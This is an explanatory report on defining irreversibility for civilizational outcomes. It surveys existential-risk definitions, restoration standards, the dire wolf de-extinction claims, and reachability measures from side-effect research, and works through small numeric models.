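# Defining irreversibility for civilizational outcomes: baselines, reachability and degrees

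## What is being defined, and why it matters

An irreversible outcome is, roughly, one that nobody can undo. Physicists use the word for processes that increase entropy, and lawyers and economists use it for some kinds of environmental damage. Philosophers who study the long-term future apply it to events that could permanently set the course of human civilization, such as extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a world regime that never falls. This report covers that last use. An exact definition must specify what would count as undoing the outcome, who might try, what tools they would have, and how long they could take.

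Irreversible outcomes matter because people don't know which future would be best. They disagree, and even those who agree may be wrong, but they can still try to avoid situations that later generations could not correct. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that present ideas about what is valuable may be confused, and that people may not yet be able to imagine the best ends open to them. If so, there is great value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognize what is good and steer toward it. Economists have a related concept called quasi-option value, which is the extra value of waiting to commit until one has learned more. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked the most desirable but was in fact dismally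 flawed.

Following this advice can require change. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which can hover for a while but will crash when its fuel runs out, so it is safer to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Anyone following the advice therefore needs a way to tell changes that close off the future from changes that merely alter it.

### Two wordings that rest on permanence

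The literature on existential risk usually marks that difference with the word "permanent". Bostrom's *Existential Risks* introduced the first wording in 2002, counting a risk as existential if a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2012 version, which most later writers quote, covers both "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

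Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition omits the word "permanent", but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that Ord intends that condition too. Ord's introduction supports this, since it excludes "new dark ages", however terrible, and reserves the term for permanent destruction. "Potential" is also difficult to interpret, because its several readings differ over which futures still count as open.

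A loss is "drastic" if it is large and "permanent" if no one can recover what was lost, so a loss can be permanent but fairly small. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions why concern should be limited to drastic losses, and draws attention to moments of lock-in, when a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes "effectively permanent". Irreversibility therefore covers more than existential catastrophe.

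Neither Bostrom nor Ord defines permanence in the wording itself. Some of their surrounding remarks concern what actually happens. In Bostrom's list of catastrophes, for example, an "unrecovered collapse" is one in which humanity loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it. Other remarks concern what could happen. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an "endurable" disaster because humanity could eventually recover, and the later paper explains "irremediably" as meaning that something "cannot feasibly be subsequently put right". Ord likewise writes of an "unrecoverable" collapse. These ideas differ because a condition that people could end at any time, but never do, is permanent without being irreversible. Greaves also distinguishes the two, and mentions irreversibility as a further condition one might add to permanence.

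Permanence is not quite literal, even when it refers only to what actually happens. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a "never-ending" cycle of collapse and recovery would eventually end in extinction, though only after a very long time.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth, leaving only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. Not counting this as an existential catastrophe would exclude the kind of event that people have reason to prevent, but if it counts and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, so that the takeover is a catastrophe and a later escape is a great gain. Greaves uses a similar case, with about a 1 percent chance of overthrow, and agrees that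 such a small chance of escape should not disqualify it. Ord takes the same view in his book, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. He writes that a destroyed potential may leave "some remote chance of recovery", and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

That vagueness matters in practice. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, maxipok, for people acting for humanity's sake: maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. To apply it, they must first decide whether a regime with a 1 percent chance of falling counts as an existential catastrophe, and whether one with a 10 or 40 percent chance does.

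### Two ways for a definition to fail

A definition of irreversibility can be so broad that every outcome meets it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) complains that the idea "remains poorly defined" and adds, "Because time is linear, any loss is, in a sense, irreversible." In that sense, even an hour spent in a traffic jam is an irreversible loss. Irreversibility in physics is just as broad. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) note that complete reversibility is an ideal that no real process attains.

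The same problem arises less obviously when people measure losses of value. Greaves describes an admittedly unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, all of whom are tortured throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. Whether the loss is permanent depends on the date from which we count. If we add up the value of humanity's future from the 2020s onward, a large part of that sum is lost forever. If we instead assess, at each later date, the value of the future from that date onward, nothing is missing after 2200. Every harm is permanent under the first method, even the traffic jam, so a condition of permanence can exclude the sadist's case only under the second.

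The opposite failure is a definition so strict that no outcome meets it. Greaves observes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity after extinction, down to the last atom. If "irreversible" means that the chance of return is exactly zero, then probably nothing is irreversible, not even extinction. Less exotically, a future civilization with enough time, energy and knowledge might rebuild almost anything. A natural reply is that such possibilities are not "live" ones. Greaves answers that the line between live and bare possibilities must itself depend on how probable they are. The reply is therefore sound, but it requires someone to choose a probability threshold.

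Both readings make the word useless, along with any advice built on it. If every outcome is irreversible, "avoid irreversible outcomes" forbids every policy, including doing nothing, since doing nothing also uses up time. If no outcome is irreversible, the same advice permits everything. We can fix the broad reading by saying what must come back. If the driver only needs to reach the office, for example, the lost hour need not matter. Fixing the strict reading means limiting the means, time and odds of recovery that count. Sunstein's later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), touches on both points in examining what people mean by "gone forever". Some losses are irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, and others because whatever can be done is not enough by some standard, which has to be specified.

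### How environmental scientists use the word

Scientists who study environmental change caused by humans often don't define irreversibility or reversibility, even when the term is central to their work. Buhr and colleagues began with 14,705 database records and read 996 papers in full. In 91 of these, published between 1997 and 2023, irreversibility or reversibility was central to the argument, the rationale or the results. Of those 91 papers, 74.7 percent gave no definition.

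Papers that don't define the word can still convey some of what they mean by it. In 54.9 percent of the 91 papers, the researchers tied the word to a scale of decades, centuries or millennia, while 18.7 percent gave no clear timescale. Writers who set a time horizon disagree about its length. Two influential papers on climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of under 100 years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

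Buhr and colleagues distinguish a relative from a categorical sense of "irreversible". In the relative sense, a change is irreversible on some scale that matters to people but may well be reversible beyond it, as when an ice sheet melts and regrows over geological time. In the categorical sense, reversal is impossible, technically or in principle, and their examples are extinction, total collapse and severe water pollution. The distinction is useful, but these examples fit the categorical sense poorly. It is odd to call polluted water beyond repair in principle, and Buhr and colleagues themselves mention that proponents of de-extinction technologies claim to be able to reverse even the loss of a species. Some categorical uses may be relative ones with unstated limits.

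Written definitions can also conflict. Buhr and colleagues reprint two from the glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment report, a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, recovery must take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If a lake turns foul in five years and clears naturally in fifty, the change is irreversible under the fifth report's definition, but not under the sixth's if the time scale of interest is a few centuries. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so whether people could clean up the lake sooner doesn't affect either classification.

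The review covers only natural science and excludes work centered on human societies, so it doesn't show how philosophers write. But its main recommendation, that authors state the scales of time and space they mean, applies to civilizations with little change.

### A template with six parts

A usable statement about irreversibility must specify more than time and space. Under the working template, an outcome is irreversible in a stated respect, against a stated baseline, for a stated party, with stated means, within a stated time, and at a stated level of probability or cost. The baseline is the state or course of events used for comparison. The party is the person, group or all of humanity that would have to reverse the outcome, and the means are the technology, knowledge and resources it is assumed to have.

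Suppose a town fells an old oak wood to build a road, and later regrets it.

| Part | Entry for the felled wood |
|---|---|
| Respect | A wood of 300-year-old oaks on the site |
| Baseline | The wood as it stood the day before the felling |
| Party | The town council |
| Means | Planting and forestry methods available today |
| Time | 100 years |
| Level | At least an even chance of success, within the parks budget |

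No oak planted now will be 300 years old in a century, so the felling is irreversible on these terms. If the council has 400 years, it may well be able to reverse the felling by removing the road and planting acorns. Both verdicts are correct because they assume different time limits.

For readers who prefer symbols, let *A* be the set of all courses of action open to the party with the stated means and at no more than the stated cost. The outcome is irreversible if

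max over *a* in *A* of Pr(the stated respect matches the baseline at some point within time *T*, given *a*) < *p*,

where *p* is the required chance of success. With *p* close to zero and *T* without limit, this comes near the strict reading on which nothing is irreversible. If the stated respect is "everything, including the date", every outcome qualifies. The formula looks at the best action available to the party, whether or not the party would choose it.

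Under this template, an irreversible outcome need not be bad. But Buhr and colleagues conclude that in environmental research irreversibility has become a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates a change. Definitions of existential catastrophe also include an evaluation, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to this in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the field to one group's values, and they want to separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of which societies are good. One can accept this separation for irreversibility without accepting it for catastrophe. Whether a return is possible is a separate question from whether it is desirable, although values may still guide which respect one asks about.

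### Five test cases

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. The first three cases below follow that division. The cases of the contented world and the abolition of slavery help distinguish being unable to return from being unwilling to, and irreversibility from badness.

- Extinction. Every human being dies, and no successor carries on what people valued in human life. Bostrom allows that a new intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years during which Earth might remain habitable, but thinks this far from certain.

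- Collapse to pre-industrial life. A war or pandemic kills most of the population, and the survivors live by subsistence farming without working industry. Greaves describes a version in which advanced technology never re-emerges, while Bostrom wants a specific reason, such as the destruction of a critical resource, before accepting that people would fail to rebuild.

- An enforced world tyranny. One regime rules the whole Earth and uses mass surveillance to stop rebellions before they spread. Most of its subjects would end it if they could, and their chance of doing so is small but not zero.

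- A contented world that no longer wants any alternative. People live comfortably under a settled way of life, and they have the means to change it but no wish to. The case resembles what Ord calls a "desired dystopia", such as a world that never recognizes some grave injustice, except that it is left open whether this world is a bad one.

- A reform almost everyone welcomes. Every country has abolished slavery, and hardly anyone wants it back. A return would need no lost technology or missing resource, and few people would regret it if a return became impossible.

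## What would have to be restored: the same thing, its function or its value

Whether a loss can be undone depends first on what would have to be restored. In the 19th century, the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned some felled riverside poplars near Oxford and wrote of the loss as final. The poplars have been replanted twice since then, as Westeren (2025) notes in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, and tall trees are again reflected in the water much as Hopkins saw them. The loss was temporary if Hopkins missed the view, but permanent if he missed those particular trees, which replanting can't bring back. He may also have missed some value the trees had for him, and we can't ask him whether the new ones have it.

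### Three standards of sameness

Undoing a loss means ending up with something that counts as the same as what was lost, and "the same" can mean at least three things here. Let *x* be what existed before the loss and *y* what exists after an attempt to undo it.

- Identity: *y* is *x* itself, or is exactly like *x*.
- Function: *y* does the same work as *x*, for a stated list of tasks and to a stated level.
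- Value: *y* is worth at least as much as *x*, on a stated measure of worth.

Identity can mean being the same thing or being in the same state, and one is possible without the other. If a museum recovers a stolen painting with a scratch on it, it has the same painting in a different state. A perfect forgery would match the original's state but still be a different painting. Greaves's quantum fluctuation would restore humanity's earlier state after extinction, but the people in it might not be the people who died.

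Restoration can meet one standard without meeting the others. If a flood rusts solid a clock inherited from a grandfather, the owner still has the same clock, but it no longer tells the time. A replacement would tell the time, but it wouldn't be the grandfather's clock. The owner might accept a sum of money as worth just as much, which would restore the value but neither the clock nor its function.

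Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, make a similar point with escargot tongs. A guest who breaks the host's tongs and buys new ones has not strictly reversed anything, since every object is unique. But the new tongs grip snails as well as the old ones did, and in that sense anything with a role in a wider system can have a substitute. Pols and Romijn treat this as another form of the puzzle that either every change or none can count as irreversible, for which they refer readers to Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001). Their own solution is to make reversibility relative to the people affected, but this does not settle what those people would need to get back.

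### Thermodynamic, medical and economic senses

Some of the confusion arises because disciplines use different standards. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each, he identifies what the word applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

In the thermodynamic sense, a physical process is reversible only if the system and its surroundings can both return exactly to their earlier states, so the standard is identity of state. Buhr and colleagues, citing Manson, treat this sense as purely descriptive. Mixing milk into coffee is irreversible whether or not anyone considers it a loss.

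In medicine, "irreversible" describes changes in a living body. According to *The nature of diseases*, normal bodily processes cause no irreversible changes, but a disease may if full restoration doesn't follow. A broken leg has healed if it bears weight again, which is a standard of function. Doctors don't usually expect the same cells back. The medical sense is also partly evaluative, because judging health involves a view of how a body ought to work. Norton (1995), in *Objectivity, Intrinsicality, and Sustainability*, agrees with the philosopher James Nelson that even ecosystem health has both descriptive and normative content.

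Economists call spending or investment irreversible when it is a sunk cost, meaning money that the investor can't get back, whether or not spending it was a mistake. Sunstein gives advertising as an example, and bank deposits and bonds as examples of reversible investments. Many purchases fall in between. If a firm buys a van for $30,000 and could resell it for $20,000, a third of the purchase is irreversible. The standard for reversal here is value, measured in money. Calculating the irreversible share requires only prices, so this sense looks descriptive, although prices depend on what buyers value.

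Writers on existential risk are closest to the medical sense when they speak of a collapse from which humanity never "recovers". They have in mind something like a body that used to work and will not heal, rather than a failure to restore the original material or compensate for its lost value. They therefore need some account of what it means for a civilization to work properly.

### Restoring function, and what that leaves out

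Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility in terms of function, as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". It comes in degrees, and the key terms have to be specified case by case. If a city drains a wetland that cleaned its water and then builds a treatment plant, it restores that function but not the wetland itself. Whether it has reversed the change depends on whether cleaning water was the only function specified.

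This definition has the advantage of being consistent with thermodynamics, since a system can regain its performance without regaining its exact earlier state. People can also test whether performance has been regained, for example by measuring whether the water is clean.

Pols and Romijn object that a focus on system functions leaves out things that people value for their own sake. A community may value a sacred grove, an ancestral burial site or a work of art in this way, and planting another grove or making a replica would not restore what the community had lost. Pols and Romijn compare this to the way the birth of one baby doesn't reverse the murder of another. They raise the same worry about the European Union's No Net Loss initiative, which allows developers to destroy an ecosystem if they offset the lost biodiversity elsewhere. Total biodiversity may stay the same, but the people who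 lived beside the original ecosystem may not accept the exchange.

Such attachments don't require anything mysterious, or even true beliefs. For a long time, Westeren mistook some stumps farther down the Thames for the remains of Hopkins's poplars. By the time Westeren learned that they were unrelated trees, they had become part of many summer walks and much thinking about nature, so their removal would still have been a personal loss. Other stumps could have looked just as good, but they would not have been the ones Westeren had walked past for years.

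Verbruggen's account partly answers this objection. It includes substitutability as a variable, which depends on how much weight one gives to a valued thing's strict identity and how much to its functional performance. If a community put all the weight on identity in the case of its grove, no new grove would count as a substitute. The objection is therefore stronger against the short definition than against the whole account. But whether the loss counts as irreversible then depends largely on the weights, and one cannot determine those weights by studying the grove as a system. One might try to avoid this by listing "being our ancestors' grove" among the functions, but only the original grove can perform that function, so the functional standard would also require the original grove.

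### Substitutes, compensation and unique losses

A substitute serves the same purpose as the lost thing, while compensation leaves the loser as well off in some other way. If a mine poisons a village's well, piped water is a substitute, and cash or a new school is compensation. The villagers might even prefer the compensation, but they would still have no water. Compensation can therefore meet the value standard without meeting the functional one.

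It seems that people can make up for some losses without undoing them. If compensation counted as reversal, almost any loss would be reversible, and a government could "reverse" the disappearance of a species by building enough hospitals. The US Supreme Court came near this point in a 1987 case from Alaska, which Sunstein discusses. The Court refused to presume that environmental harm is irreparable, but it also said that such harm "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". It didn't explain why, but Sunstein takes the remark as an implicit recognition that some goods are incommensurable with money, meaning that people don't value those goods and money in the same way or along the same scale.

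Sunstein draws a similar distinction between two conceptions of irreversible harm. One, from environmental economics, is a loss of flexibility, and Sunstein thinks it fits climate change best. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. If people learn in 2060 that warming does more damage than they expected, they can cut emissions then, but undoing the earlier buildup may be impossible or extremely expensive. Cutting sooner keeps open the option of a smaller buildup, which can be worth paying for. But money spent on new power plants can't be recovered either, so both cutting early and waiting can cause irreversible losses.

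The other conception, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique. Sunstein thinks it best fits the extinction of species. People who object to the loss of tigers or elephants mean that these animals are not interchangeable with money or with other animals, as well as that losing them would be expensive. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, extends both conceptions to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

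These two losses can occur separately. A country that commits to an ordinary power plant design gives up flexibility but destroys nothing unique. Sunstein argues that unique things are not infinitely valuable, since people pay limited amounts to protect species and even their own children. Some irreversible losses, such as the removal of wisdom teeth, matter so little that people take no special precautions against them.

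*Irreversible loss* (Spiekermann 2022) offers a conception of irreversibility that avoids the objection that all processes are irreversible. Specifying what must be restored, the remedy for the lost hour in traffic, also works for physical processes. People can dig out a drained pond and let rain refill it, even though no one can send each drop back along its path.

Even with a conception that escapes the objection, we still don't know which losses to worry about. In a talk called *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) compared the Great Barrier Reef with a local pond that someone fills in. Losing the pond might be just as irreversible, yet people worry much less about it. He argued that we need a substantial theory of what will be valuable to future generations to explain the difference. That seems right, so the definition of irreversibility doesn't have to explain why the reef matters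 more.

### The new dire wolves

Extinction is a standard example of a loss that can't be reversed, but Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, says it has brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that vanished roughly 12,000 to 13,000 years ago. The company recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull. It then made 20 edits to 14 genes in gray wolves, according to TRT World's *Scientists have revived the dire wolf, marking the first de-extinction in history*. Surrogate dogs gave birth to two males, Romulus and Remus, in October 2024 and a female, Khaleesi, in January 2025. On December 1, 2026, the company announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost, bringing the total to five.

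The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026) carries a headline calling the animals the first species resurrected after extinction. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals* (2026) says only that the company engineered the pups to resemble dire wolves, which is the accurate description.

The attempt fails the identity standard by a wide margin. In *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"*, the biologist Coyne (2026) puts the difference between gray wolves and dire wolves at 12 million DNA bases. If each of the 20 edits changed one base, the company removed about one in 600,000 of those differences. Coyne concludes that the result is a gray wolf with a few altered features. He notes that even the white coat comes from mutations that already occur in dogs or wolves.

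However, Elinor Karlsson, a geneticist who advises the company, says the pups carry genetic variants that had not existed for over 10,000 years. So the company may have reversed the loss of those variants, though not the loss of the species. Enough editing could in principle restore the species if a species is a kind of animal with a certain genome, but not if it is an unbroken line of ancestors and descendants, because that line ended in the Ice Age.

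The pups don't currently meet the functional standard either. Dire wolves were top predators from modern Venezuela to Canada, whereas Colossal's first three wolves live on a 2,000-acre preserve. Geo News' *Colossal's dire wolves are now living as pack for first time* quotes the company's chief animal officer as saying that they are good at hunting but "bad at the killing part". In their first successful chase they caught a rabbit and kept it alive, though they have since mastered small prey and begun to pursue deer. National Geographic reports that it isn't clear what would happen if the wolves roamed free. Many other Ice Age mammals died out along with the dire wolf, so part of its ecological role may no longer exist.

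Under the value standard, the answer varies more because it depends on why people value the animal. Mark Fox, the tribal chairman of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation in North Dakota, told reporters that the dire wolf's presence would remind people of their duty to protect the Earth. An animal that looks like a dire wolf might do that quite well. But someone who values the dire wolf as a product of its own long history will see a new animal in place of the old one. Katz (2018), in *Replacement and irreversibility*, makes this complaint about ecological restoration in general, which he thinks replaces old entities with new ones "in an attempt to reverse the irreversible". Sunstein mentions a similar view of wild rivers, that an artificial watercourse is not an adequate substitute because people valued the river partly for its origins.

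So the five wolves don't reverse the extinction if reversing it means restoring the same species or its function. If it means restoring what people valued, the wolves do so only for people who wanted something fairly modest. None of this proves that a species can never return. Coyne says Colossal has moved its target date for a woolly mammoth from 2028 to about 2030, and doubts that it will meet the new date.

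### A civilization that rebuilds differently

In a happier version of the collapse to pre-industrial life, the survivors' descendants have science, industry and stable government again after 1,500 years. They speak languages that don't exist today. Several present-day peoples have left no descendants, and the new courts, schools and governments don't resemble ours. Have these people undone the collapse?

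Under a strict identity standard they have not, but that verdict is almost useless. Most of today's languages and institutions would also be replaced over fifteen centuries of peace, and no one would call that a collapse. All of history is irreversible if the standard is applied to a whole civilization. It is useful only for particular items, such as one language or one temple.

Function gives a more helpful answer once someone lists the functions that must be restored. If the list contains feeding people, curing disease and doing research, the new civilization may have recovered completely. Most writers on existential risk would probably add the ability to notice and correct moral mistakes, since they want to preserve it for the future. A society could regain today's industry without regaining that ability, in which case it would have recovered under the shorter list but not the longer one.

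Whether value has been restored depends on which theory of value one uses. If all that matters is how many people live and how well their lives go, the new civilization might match or exceed what ours would have achieved from then on, and the replacement of our languages by new ones would be no loss. Westeren defends a pluralist view, on which things are valuable in several ways and some things are irreplaceable. Westeren's examples of things at risk from climate change include reindeer herding among the Sami of Lapland and the Neolithic site of Skara Brae in Orkney. On this view, a flourishing new world could be as good as the old one overall and still lack irreplaceable things that the old one had.

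Scientific knowledge can return in the strict sense. A physicist in the new civilization who works out the laws of motion has found the same laws, and engineers may arrive at many of the same machines. But nobody will write Hopkins's poem again by studying trees, so if every copy disappears, the poem is gone. The same goes for a language that no one recorded and the stories people told only in it. Surviving records would let later scholars recover part of a language, though not the community that spoke it. The people who died in the collapse don't come back under any standard that treats a person as more than a set of jobs someone else can do. Pols and Romijn's remark about the two babies applies to billions of people.

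These losses are irreversible, but they don't make the collapse an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. Bostrom's "unrecovered collapse" concerns lost economic and technological capability, which is a matter of function, and his phrase "desirable future development" concerns value. Neither requires that the same cultures survive. This is reasonable for a concept meant to pick out the very worst outcomes, but it means that humanity's recovery doesn't imply that everything important has come back.

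Suppose humans die out and, hundreds of millions of years later, another intelligent species evolves on Earth and builds a civilization as good as any humans could have built. This might restore function and value without restoring humanity. Ord's definition refers to humanity's potential, so, read literally, it would still count the extinction as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include the new species. Whether the extinction is irreversible in this case depends on whether humanity matters for its own sake or for what it could have achieved. People who agree on all the facts about both species can still disagree about that.

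## Reachability: which states can still be got to

Once people agree on what a recovery would have to restore, they can ask whether the world can still reach that state. Reachability is how likely agents are to get from one state of the world to another, and how soon, if they act to get there. Computer scientists have defined it formally, mostly in work on preventing robots and software from doing lasting damage. The mathematics doesn't depend on who the agent is, so it can also describe a civilization, although the numbers would then be guesses.

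### States, policies and dead ends

The usual framework is a Markov decision process. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) uses a version with a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent chooses an action. A move from one state to the next is a transition. A policy fixes one action for every state.

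A town of one-way streets can illustrate reachability. The junctions are the states, and a driver's turns are the actions. A policy specifies a turn for every junction, including those the driver hopes to avoid. One street leads into a car park with no exit. The car park is an absorbing state, meaning a state that no action leaves. If it had a barrier that opened for one minute a year, it would not be absorbing, though the difference might not matter to the driver.

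"Markov" means that the chances for the next step depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. History often matters for a civilization. If an industrial society has burned the coal that was easy to mine, recovery may be harder after a second collapse than after a first. A modeler can handle this by treating the two collapses as different states. In general, a state has to include everything that affects what can happen next, and such a complete description of the world is hard to give.

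### The formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop artificial agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y* under policy π, E is the probability-weighted average, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent is sure to arrive in exactly three steps, the reachability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and the reachability is 0.

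The maximum means that R describes the policy that does best at reaching *y*. In a finite model there is always such a policy.

A discount factor γ below 1 makes late arrivals count for less than early ones. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives γ a less arbitrary interpretation, as the chance that the process continues for another step. If γ = 0.9, there is a 10 percent chance of the process ending at each step, and R is the chance of reaching the target state before that happens.

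With γ = 1, the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Reachability is then the highest probability of ever arriving that any policy π can achieve, or max over π of P(N < ∞). Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability approaches this value as γ approaches 1. A state that the agent is certain to reach scores 1, whether it takes one step or a million.

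To calculate R, one can take the steps one at a time. The reachability of a state from itself is 1. From any other state,

R(x; y) = γ × max over actions a of Σ p(z | x, a) R(z; y),

where the sum runs over every state *z* that might come next, and p(z | x, a) is the chance of landing there. In other words, one takes the best available action, averages the reachability of *y* over the places it might lead, and discounts once for the step.

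### Five worlds, one step per century

A small model with invented numbers shows how the formula treats the test cases. It has five states: extinction, the collapse, the tyranny, the contented world, and an open world somewhat like the present one, from which people could still take the future in many directions. Each step lasts a century and γ is 0.9. The people in the model follow the best policy for getting wherever they are trying to go, under these rules:

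- From the open world, they can reach any other state in one step.
- From the collapse, they have a 0.3 chance per century of returning to the open world. If they fail, they stay where they are and can try again.
- From the tyranny, the chance is 0.01 per century.
- From the contented world, they are certain to succeed in one step.
- Extinction is absorbing.
- Every living state can reach extinction in one step. All other routes pass through the open world.

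Let *r* be the reachability of the open world from the collapse. After one century, people have a 0.3 chance of being back in the open world, where reachability is 1, and a 0.7 chance of still being in the collapse, where it is *r*. So r = 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7r), which gives r = 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73. The same equation with a 0.01 chance of return gives about 0.083 for the tyranny. The contented world scores 0.9, because the return takes exactly one step, and extinction scores 0.

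The tyranny's figure is well above 1 percent because its subjects can try again every century. If γ is the chance that the story continues, they have about a one in twelve chance of escaping before it ends.

### Comparing access to every state

The simplest way to turn reachability into a measure of loss is to subtract it from 1, which gives what Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. This measure is crude because it depends on a single destination. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both get the maximum score of 1, because in either case the state in which every vase was intact can no longer be reached.

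Their alternative, relative reachability, uses every state as a possible destination. If *b* is the baseline state and *x* is the present one,

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. For each state *s*, one works out how much harder it is to reach from *x* than from *b*, entering zero if it is no harder. The average of these losses is the score, so despite the name, a high relative reachability is bad.

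Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a room containing two vases, which has four states: both vases intact, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. With γ = 1, breaking the left vase makes two of the four states unreachable (both intact and only the right broken), so it scores 1/2. Breaking both vases makes three states unreachable and scores 3/4.

In the five-state model, if the open world is the baseline and the tyranny arrives, the reachability of the open world falls from 1 to 0.083. The collapse and the contented world used to be one step away, each with a reachability of 0.9. The path to them now runs through the open world, so each falls to 0.9 × 0.083, or about 0.074. Extinction is as reachable as before, and the tyranny is more reachable. The five losses in reachability are 0.917, 0.826, 0.826, 0 and 0, which average about 0.51.

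| Present state | Reachability of the open world (γ = 0.9) | Relative reachability against the open world (γ = 0.9) | Relative reachability against the open world (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Tyranny | 0.083 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Contented world | 0.9 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.74 | 0.8 |

With γ = 0.9, the relative reachability scores would all change if the baseline were a different state.

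### The Box test

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in several gridworlds, simple computer environments made of squares. In one called Box, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box down into a corner, from which no one can retrieve it, or a slightly longer route by pushing the box to the right, where it can still be moved.

The agent cannot return to the exact starting state after taking either route. An agent that pushes the box right can push it back, but ends up on the wrong side of the box. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum on both routes and gives the agent no reason to protect the box.

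The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal, minus 1 for each move and a penalty for its effects on the environment. The results are averages over 20 runs, on a scale where 1 meant taking the safe route and 0 meant leaving the box in the corner. Agents with an unreachability penalty scored 0 under all three baselines tested, no better than an agent with no penalty. Agents with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 under all three.

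In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues repeated the test with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, where each task is to reach some state. An agent with a reward for plain reversibility still left the box in the corner every time. An agent with the future-task reward never left it there when it calculated the reward exactly, but did so in about 22 percent of episodes when a neural network estimated the reward.

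The researchers designed the comparison to expose this weakness, so the result is unsurprising. It confirms the argument but doesn't show that relative reachability would work anywhere more complicated. The exact version requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible beyond gridworlds. But the weakness that the comparison exposed is serious for civilizations, because almost anything people do makes the exact present state unreachable. If every irreversible step gets the maximum penalty, the penalty gives no reason to prefer a small step to a large one.

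It's also odd to call the longer route irreversible merely because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. An appendix to the 2018 paper addresses this by giving partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. If δ is the distance between the two states, the credit is e^(−δ), so a perfect match earns 1, a distance of 0.1 earns about 0.9 and a distance of 3 earns about 0.05. How δ is measured depends on whether the standard is identity, function or value. A civilization that has rebuilt its industry but speaks new languages is close to the old one if δ measures function, and far from it if δ measures cultural identity.

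### What the scores get wrong

With γ = 1, the tyranny scores 0, meaning fully reversible, because a 1 percent chance per century adds up to certainty over unlimited centuries. But the average wait is 10,000 years, longer than all of recorded history, and few people would call such a regime fully reversible.

The result also requires that nothing else can end the tyranny first, which is a generous assumption. If each century brings a 1 percent chance of escape and a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone, the probability of ever escaping is one half. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ends agriculture for decades and no humans survive.

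A discount factor below 1 avoids the problem, but someone has to choose it. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the reachability of the open world from 0.083 to about 0.5 starting from the tyranny, and from 0.73 to about 0.97 starting from the collapse. The two cases are far apart at either setting, but the choice of γ changes the description of the tyranny from "almost hopeless" to "an even chance".

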